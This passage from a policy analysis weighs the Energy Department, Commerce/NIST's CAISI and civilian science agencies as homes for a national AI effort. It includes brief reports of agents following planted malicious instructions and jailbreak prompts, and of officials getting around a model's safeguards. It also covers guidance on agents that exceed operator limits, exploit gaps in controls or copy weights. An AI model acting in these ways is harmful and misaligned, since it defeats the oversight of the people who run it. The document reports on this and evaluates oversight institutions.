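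The Energy Department's weakness is supervision. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because workers had packed it with wheat-based cat litter instead of clay litter. The accident closed the repository for almost three years.

Livermore, in California, opened in September 1952 because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies in the Air Force thought that Los Alamos was too slow with the hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers had opposed a second laboratory. Livermore's first two devices failed badly in 1953, and one of them left much of its test tower standing. Livermore's designers recovered, and the two laboratories eventually reviewed each other's work as well as competed for projects.

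Their rivalry could also encourage exaggeration. In the 1980s Teller told officials that Livermore was making great progress on an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that might shoot down missiles. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, drafted corrections, but the director would not let him send them, and he gave up his post in 1985. According to press reports that year, scientists at Los Alamos had found that the test instruments made the beam look brighter than it was. Los Alamos physicists could check the claim because they had the clearances and the skill, and they had nothing to lose if it was wrong. Two AI laboratories in one programme could check each other in this way only if each had access to the other's results.

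Congress later required the heads of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, to report each year their own judgement of whether the warheads are safe and reliable without a nuclear test. Cabinet secretaries may add comments but must pass the reports unaltered to the president, who sends them to Congress. Nothing comparable exists for AI models, although the requirement would be easy to copy. If the technical director of a state laboratory had to sign such a report every year, its managers would find it hard to hide a warning.

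### The scandal of 1999

In 1999 a congressional committee reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied secret computer codes onto tapes. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and when he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets, the judge apologised to him. By then, a presidential panel under former senator Warren Rudman had called the Energy Department a dysfunctional bureaucracy that could not reform itself.

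Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to run the weapons laboratories and plants. It is part of the Energy Department, but the secretary and deputy secretary are the only department officials outside the agency who can give its staff orders. Supporters hoped this would clarify responsibility and tighten security. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Two years later a panel appointed by Congress concluded that the reform had not created the effective organisation legislators wanted.

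The Energy Department requested $53.9 billion for 2027, of which $32.8 billion, about 61 percent, is for nuclear security work under the NNSA rather than civilian science.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former IBM executive, directs it. His staff are building a platform that connects AI models to supercomputers, laboratory instruments and federal data. Gil told legislators that a scientist can already pose a question and have software book time on a supercomputer, analyse the results and start an experiment, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

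By November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had promised a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). In July the Energy Department chose 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026).

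Twelve larger awards, worth $159 million, followed in October. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its fusion device, and a team in San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects are at an early stage, and nobody has shown that the programme has made research more productive.

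Some scientists have turned to Genesis because the administration cut off their other funding. Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that the programme funding a grant he was trying to renew would end. He then won Genesis money to design genomes with AI, as Riddle (2026) reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. Gil denies that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

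Congress has been cautious about funding the department's AI work. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, mainly to support three AI supercomputers, while proposing to cut the Office of Science by 13 percent. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the $1.2 billion would come from hydrogen projects that Congress had already funded. Both chambers rejected the plan. House appropriators gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science more than requested, and the Senate's draft allows about $468 million for Genesis work in three offices, roughly half of one percent of the annual cost of an Apollo-scale project. In late November the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final figure.

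Officials describe the programme's leadership differently. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* refers to "the Department’s Genesis Mission", but NIST says that the White House science office leads it. Both descriptions may be fair, with the White House setting the goals and Gil running the work. The difference would matter if the programme grew large enough for agencies to compete for control of it.

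### Computers, borrowed models and bomb designers

The department ran the three fastest supercomputers in the world on the November 2025 list, at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne. But the list ranks machines by a calculation typical of scientific simulation, and AI companies seldom enter theirs. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne, is to have 100,000 Nvidia processors, about half as many as Elon Musk's xAI already had at one site in 2025. Gil has complained about the government's shortage of AI computing (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Companies are helping to fill the gap. Under a deal for machines at Oak Ridge, the chip maker AMD and its partners supply equipment and capital and share the computing time.

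The laboratories have mostly worked with frontier models built by others. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Gil told a House committee that Genesis would rely on many specialised models rather than a single all-purpose system, and that companies could not have any model trained on classified information (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Question Feasibility, Costs of Trump’s Genesis AI Mission*). He reasoned that a model represents its data and should have the same protection. That is a sensible rule for model weights, and departments with less experience guarding secrets could adopt it.

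Nuclear knowledge is the department's strongest qualification for testing AI models. NNSA staff began examining Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. They could not give the company bomb designs, so they gave it a list of warning signs to look for in conversations, which Anthropic used to build a filter. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, on artificial test prompts, the filter caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It may do worse in practice because real users' messages are more varied. Still, the agency had turned secret nuclear expertise into something a private company could use, which the NSA and CAISI would both find hard to do alone.

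The laboratories also have specialists in biological and chemical weapons. According to Horizon, when CAISI's future looked doubtful in mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the Energy Department as one place that could take over tests of such risks. The department and ten of its laboratories already belonged to a testing task force that officials set up in November 2024, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

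### Two agreements with NIST

The Energy Department and NIST have signed two agreements on AI with quite different aims. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI and included the NNSA. It let the laboratories lend experts to the institute that is now CAISI, and its planned work included studying how AI models might threaten public safety, energy supplies and critical infrastructure, according to Bennet (2026, *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*).

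In August 2026 NIST signed another agreement, this time with the department's Office of Science, to support the Genesis Mission. It covers biotechnology, quantum science and new materials. NIST's main contributions are two centres it runs with the non-profit MITRE. Staff at one want to use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The other will develop AI agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks and repair the damage.

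Both projects may be worthwhile, but neither tests whether frontier models are dangerous. The new agreement suggests that cooperation between agencies follows the president's priorities, and that a shared interest in testing can fade without a dispute between them. It does not prove that officials have lost interest in safety, because the 2024 agreement may still be in use.

### Could Energy lead?

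The best argument for the Energy Department is that its scientists do both open research and secret weapons work under one secretary. An Oak Ridge team could publish a method for testing models while a Livermore team used it on classified material. The Commerce Department doesn't have the secret facilities, and the Defense Department lacks a comparable tradition of open physics. Energy also has experience certifying nuclear weapons that it isn't allowed to test fully, a problem similar to the one testers of a very capable model would face.

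The 1999 law weakens this argument. Gil directs Genesis but cannot give orders to the NNSA's staff, so only the secretary and deputy secretary have authority over both halves of the programme. A lead agency that relied on moving knowledge between the halves would need a director with authority over both, and Congress might see that as undoing its reform.

A state laboratory would face a harder obstacle, because no national laboratory is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. Its managers would need to hire people from the AI companies or contract the work back to them. The department's security record also raises doubts about whether it could protect the finished model. Tapes of nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos, and a nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in 2012, though the NSA and its contractors have lost secrets too.

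The department's dependence on companies could also compromise its testing. If Congress passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the department's staff would judge products from the firms that supply Genesis. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the mission's partners. Gil, who would be under pressure to show results, told Congress that the one failure he worried about was "that we don’t move fast enough". He has also said that teams attack the platform to find its weaknesses, but testing the platform against hackers does not show whether a partner's model is safe to release.

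The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict because it both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors. Congress took 20 years to separate those jobs. For AI, it could separate them from the start by letting the Energy Department's laboratories run the tests while another agency chose the tests, paid for them and decided how to act on the results.

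## Commerce and NIST as the civilian home

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre at NIST, would be the obvious candidate to choose the tests if the Energy Department's laboratories ran them. Its staff already chair a task force that includes those laboratories, the military and the NSA. But CAISI has a tiny budget and no permanent director, and it cannot make a company hand over a model.

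### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its job was to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium of outside organisations. In 2024 it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It and its British counterpart tested a new model from each company before release, and it published the results. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or achievements.

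In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the work on hacking, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to look for back doors in foreign models, track competition between countries, and help resist foreign rules that the administration thought excessive. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites an earlier Wired report that staff had been told to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the models they tested. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and its best-known reports since then have been about those models.

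In October 2026 NIST's AI center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with an order on terminology that also led the NSA to rename its AI Security Center. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. The new name does not seem to have brought any new duties.

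### How the testing works

Under voluntary agreements with developers, CAISI's staff test models before and after release, sometimes with the safeguards weakened or removed. Developers don't have to act on the findings. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

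Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the May agreements allow tests in classified settings, whereas in 2025 Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations. CAISI has little expertise of its own in classified work and borrows it through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Homeland Security Department, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

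Members work together to write tests and stage attacks on models, on subjects from nuclear security to conventional weapons. A weapons designer can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, so CAISI's staff don't need to know the secret. But the staff then have to trust the designer's judgment, as NIST once trusted the NSA's on a flawed encryption standard. CAISI's director also cannot order other agencies to lend their experts.

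Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers, also worked with CAISI on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale published in October 2026. Its 600 questions have answers that could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Answering an ambiguous question is not always wrong, but Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, and found no such pattern.

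CAISI chose the subject, and Scale has kept the questions unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. In 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of Scale, one of the firms that write the government's tests.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. When prompted with a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

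CAISI (2026) then tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. One of them, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language, and CAISI keeps its tasks private. The hacking benchmark contains 285 difficult exercises. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, except for the overall rating.

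| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Rewriting software (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
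| Three mathematics contests | 96–100 | 92–95 | 90–93 | 96–97 |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from a method that examiners developed for students. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where each 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

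CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models by about eight months, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model came close to GPT-5.5 on GPQA, a public test whose results DeepSeek had reported, but it solved fewer than half as many of the hacking exercises as GPT-5.5 did.

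CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Its eight-month estimate still depends on how it weighted the tests. Each field counts equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles, with one benchmark each, make up two fifths of the rating. CAISI also had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the exercises. It promised a fuller account of the method, but a month later the White House halted its publications.

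In the 2026 report, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In 2025 CAISI had found the American model in its comparison cheaper on average, so its staff were apparently willing to publish a result that had shifted against American companies and that the Commerce Department might not have wanted.

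### Money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The British budget would therefore be about $80 million. If CAISI spent $3 million on computing and $300,000 per employee on pay, benefits and overheads, it could afford 23 people. With the same proportions, the British institute could afford about 187. These staff numbers are illustrative, but CAISI plainly cannot test every new model in depth.

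The British institute cannot compel developers to cooperate either, but it has had a more stable institutional home. CAISI has had three heads in 2026. The first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days in April. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Mullick 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*) and still held both posts in November.

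Meanwhile, White House control over CAISI had grown. In October an official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that, according to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, he had offered to share control of CAISI just before his officials began fighting to keep its work. He may have hoped that sharing control would satisfy CAISI's rivals.

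AP reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI staff now answered informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement. AP quoted critics who feared that White House staff would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring CAISI more money. Both could happen. The informality is itself a problem because Congress would have trouble finding out who had asked for a change to a report.

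### Guidance on agents that break out

CAISI could still issue general advice. On 16 October it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for companies that train and test AI agents, which can act for long periods without a person's help. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident", the central term, occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. It would not be a control incident if a hacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent would have been following someone's instructions.

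The agencies advise companies to assume that AI agents will often find and exploit gaps in the companies' controls. They recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, watching for attempts to copy model weights, and preserving the evidence after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should also bring in outside auditors and resume training only when senior leaders accept the risk. The agencies also ask companies to tell CAISI and the NSA about incidents and near misses, and to tell the public where appropriate.

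NIST's staff had been working on the subject before the summer's incidents. In March, NIST (2026) published a report on monitoring AI systems after release, in which practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, described the AI Action Plan's call for the government to prepare for AI failures. CAISI has done more than most agencies on the problem of models escaping human control.

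The practices leave out people harmed by escaped agents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the agencies wrote for developers, although about half of the known incidents reached outsiders. He counts more than 80 incidents since July, while companies have disclosed about 30. The count is his own, and his company would gain from greater concern about such attacks. Still, the delays he lists suggest that voluntary reporting is slow. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one.

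### The order against Anthropic

CAISI cannot compel companies, but the Commerce Department can. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's executive order reduced Commerce to an adviser on testing, Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he barred the company from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

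Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, presumably because it had no quick way to check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were needed. The company believed officials had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a version of Mythos that was supposed to refuse hacking tasks. It called the order disproportionate and said the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

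Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*), which normally control shipments of goods such as advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration had used them to control the weights of the most advanced models, but four months later Trump's officials said they would not enforce that rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The department gave up a published rule that covered all developers and later restricted a single company by letter.

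The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Trump's order of 2 June had not authorised advance approval of models, but export law had much the same effect during those two weeks.

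The order shows that Commerce can act within a day if it thinks a model is dangerous, but the order could also make CAISI's work harder. A developer that gives CAISI a model with its safeguards removed is helping the government find weaknesses. It may share less now that it knows a weakness can lead the same department to block the product. CAISI would be easier to trust if Congress limited what its testers could pass to the export office, with an exception for grave dangers.

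### Why companies and scientists like NIST

Companies support CAISI partly because they trust NIST's scientists. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called it "the right institutional home" for evaluating AI. Companies also support CAISI because it cannot stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI now promote private testing firms too, but they can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing would have alongside private testing. CAISI's main advantage is probably that it can compare all the companies' models on the same tests and doesn't depend on their fees.

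NIST has tested facial recognition software for more than 20 years. Companies submit their products voluntarily, and NIST publishes how each one performed. In 2019 it reported that many of the programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Asian or African American than if they were white. Developers kept submitting their products because buyers relied on the rankings. In July 2026 NIST opened a similar service that grades AI models on data kept from developers, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

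The facial recognition tests worked without legal powers because a good result helped developers sell their products. A developer gains much less from a finding that its model could help someone make nerve gas, even if the finding is never published. Voluntary testing is therefore weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, unless a buyer such as the Defense Department requires the results.

### A promoter with a testing office

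The commerce secretary's job is to help American companies sell, and Lutnick used CAISI's 2025 findings on DeepSeek for that purpose. "American AI dominates," he said, adding that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is not much evidence about foreign AI in general, though its measurements may still have been sound. Commerce would have more trouble combining promotion with testing if CAISI found a serious danger in an American model shortly before its release.

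In 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. The bureau's scientists had found by 1952 that a battery additive called AD-X2 did not work, and its maker had complained. Weeks thought the government should let customers decide. Hundreds of the bureau's staff threatened to resign, and Weeks had to take Astin back. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later confirmed the bureau's findings.

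Astin survived because he had a large, respected staff and outside scientists could check its work. A CAISI director facing critics would have a much smaller staff, and outsiders cannot check results that the White House keeps unpublished.

### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants Commerce to sponsor a National AI Laboratory, which a university or non-profit organisation would run under contract, much as contractors run the Energy Department's laboratories. The main attraction is that a contractor could offer higher salaries than NIST. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times or more. The contractor could also let its scientists publish.

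The laboratory would develop tests, study why models behave as they do, and respond quickly when a worrying model appeared. It would mostly test models that others had trained, so it would need millions of dollars of computing a year, not the hundreds of millions that training one can cost. The Federation describes two sizes:

- A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.
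- A full laboratory might resemble the Defense Department's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, 13 times CAISI's.

Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up, so a laboratory announced in early 2027 would open in the middle of 2028. Commerce has experience with only one such centre, a small cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs. CAISI would help supervise the new laboratory and would need enough experts of its own to judge the laboratory's work.

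The Federation also discusses a NIST Foundation that could raise private money for fellowships and partnerships. Donations from AI companies would bring back the conflict of interest that a public tester is supposed to avoid. Bills to write CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish but leave it inside the department that promotes sales of American technology.

A bigger laboratory would not settle that conflict either. Under the Federation's plan, the laboratory's scientists would help decide which models need export controls, so developers might be even warier of showing them unreleased work. Congress could keep the laboratory and give the export decisions to people who saw only its published results. Commerce would then have to find its own evidence before it blocked another model.

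## Civilian science agencies and open research

A research agency would avoid the Commerce Department's conflicts because it neither sells American products nor blocks exports. Its scientists also expect to publish, which would let outsiders check a national AI effort's work. The closest precedents are spaceflight and the human genome, two large programmes that several agencies wanted to run and that ended up largely under civilian scientists.

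### NASA and the secret programme beside it

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Army, Navy and Air Force all wanted to lead the American response. The Navy's first attempt exploded on its launch pad that December. Eight weeks later the Army launched Explorer 1 on a rocket built by the team of Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. Air Force leaders argued that space was simply the upper part of the air and so already belonged to them.

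President Eisenhower chose a civilian space agency, although he had spent most of his career in the Army. He wanted to stop the military services from racing each other at great expense, and his science adviser, James Killian, thought most space research had little to do with weapons. Open scientific satellites would also help establish the right to fly satellites over any country, which Eisenhower's planned spy satellites depended on. Congress passed the law creating NASA in July 1958, and the agency opened in October, built around an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff. The law left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department and let the president settle doubtful cases. It also required NASA to give its results the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination".

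The Army resisted for another year. NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, asked for about half of von Braun's team within weeks of the agency's opening, and the Army refused. In September 1959 the defense secretary made the Air Force responsible for launching military satellites, which left the Army with no use for Saturn, the giant rocket von Braun was designing, and little money to build it. Eisenhower approved the team's transfer to NASA that autumn. In July 1960 more than 4,000 people in Huntsville, Alabama, became NASA employees, and most of them kept working in the same place.

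NASA launched its rockets in public and shared data with foreign scientists, while the military programme continued in secret. Eisenhower had approved Corona, a spy satellite run by the CIA and the Air Force, before he sent Congress the NASA bill. Officials disguised it as a series of research flights called Discoverer. In August 1960 a single Corona capsule brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 spy plane's flights had. By the early 1980s the Defense Department was spending more on space than NASA. The government did not admit until 1992 that it had an agency for spy satellites.

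Officials also used NASA as cover. When Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, NASA announced that one of its weather research planes was missing. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot. Foreign scientists working with a civilian AI agency could reasonably fear similar deception if an intelligence programme shared its buildings or computers.

### The genome project

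The Energy Department proposed reading the whole human genome, about three billion letters of DNA, in 1986. Its biologists had studied radiation damage in survivors of the atomic bombs, and its laboratories had the computers and engineers for a large technical project. Many researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main sponsor of medical research, feared that the project would take money from their grants. One geneticist, David Botstein, mocked it as a programme for unemployed bomb makers. NIH leaders were lukewarm too, but they did not want another department running the biggest project in biology, behaviour that Halperin had also noticed in the armed services.

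Members of Congress threatened to decide whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or the Department of Energy would lead the Human Genome Project. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, a state whose weapons laboratories were looking for new work, sponsored a bill, and a National Research Council panel advised in early 1988 that one agency should lead. The two agencies avoided that choice in October 1988 by signing a memorandum to coordinate their work without naming a leader. They published a joint plan in 1990, and NIH paid for most of the American share of the project.

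The truce between NIH and the Department of Energy lasted because the budget grew enough for both and because they had different strengths, with geneticists at NIH and machines at Energy. A memorandum would be much less useful to agencies that want the same part of the work, such as CAISI and the NSA, which both want to test models' hacking abilities.

Both agencies were civilian, so that cannot explain why the project became so open. The scientists pushed for openness. A 1992 policy let researchers withhold their data for six months. In February 1996 the leaders of the main laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post any stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, and not to seek patents on it. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had worked this way on the roundworm genome, argued that this approach would prevent duplicated work and stop anyone from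 restricting access to the data. The funders then made it a condition of their grants.

Openness also helped a competitor, Celera, which set out in 1998 to finish the genome first. Celera combined the public data with its own and charged customers for access to the result. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had held for a time with genes that were public from the start, and found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on Celera's genes. This is good evidence for publishing scientific data, but it applies only partly to AI. A rival developer that copied a published training method could have a working system within weeks, while turning a DNA sequence into something useful takes years.

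The agencies also set aside 3 to 5 percent of their genome budgets for ethical, legal and social research, though the researchers they funded had no power to stop anything. The same share of an Apollo-scale AI project would be $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

### What the shuttle inquiries found

Inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia disasters found that NASA, a civilian agency, had listened poorly to worried engineers. This is evidence against the idea that an open civilian culture makes dangerous technology safer.

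On the evening before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the booster rockets, advised against flying. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and they thought the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and leak. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the former Army organisation in Huntsville, sharply challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch. The officials with the final say never heard about the dispute, and all seven astronauts died.

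The Rogers Commission blamed the Challenger accident on a flawed decision process, pressure to fly more often and a weakened safety staff. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was planning for 24 a year. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

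*Columbia* broke up in February 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had made a hole in the wing during launch. Engineers had seen the strike on film and asked for Defense Department pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. The investigation board found that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam, and that managers were under pressure to finish the core of the space station by February 2004. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

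In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with part of the first inquiry, arguing that the managers had followed their own rules. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, so nobody felt they were gambling. Her account is more worrying for AI than one about reckless managers, because staff who had seen an agent break out of its test environment several times without serious harm could come to treat such escapes as routine.

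NASA published its scientific results freely, but the doubts about *Challenger*'s seals and *Columbia*'s foam were in internal memos and emails. An agency can publish its research without letting staff overrule a manager. The *Columbia* board recommended military examples, including the Navy's reactor programme and its system for certifying submarines. It wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule.

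Civilian status did help after the accidents. At a televised hearing, Feynman put a piece of the seal material in iced water and showed that it lost its springiness, and both inquiries published their findings. Soviet officials, by contrast, concealed until 1986 that a trainee cosmonaut had died in 1961 in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber. Three American astronauts died in a pure-oxygen fire on the launch pad in 1967. NASA did not know about the Soviet fire, though knowing might not have saved them, since the agency already had warnings from its own oxygen fires.

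### The National Science Foundation's part in AI

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main civilian funder of university computer science. It funds 29 National AI Research Institutes, by the count of the Association of American Universities. NSF is also providing $75 million, and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million, for AI models that researchers can inspect completely. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI leads the work.

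The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics computing time, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. It began as a pilot in January 2024. Companies and other agencies contribute much of what it offers. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Its stated goals include improving AI security, trust and interpretability, which means working out why a model behaves as it does.

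The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). In September NSF instead chose supercomputer centres in San Diego and Texas to run a permanent operations centre, with $35 million over five years. It is also starting a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs, which the NSF announcement says will work with the centre. The federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The $35 million pays only for coordination, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Congress has appropriated nothing close to $2.6 billion.

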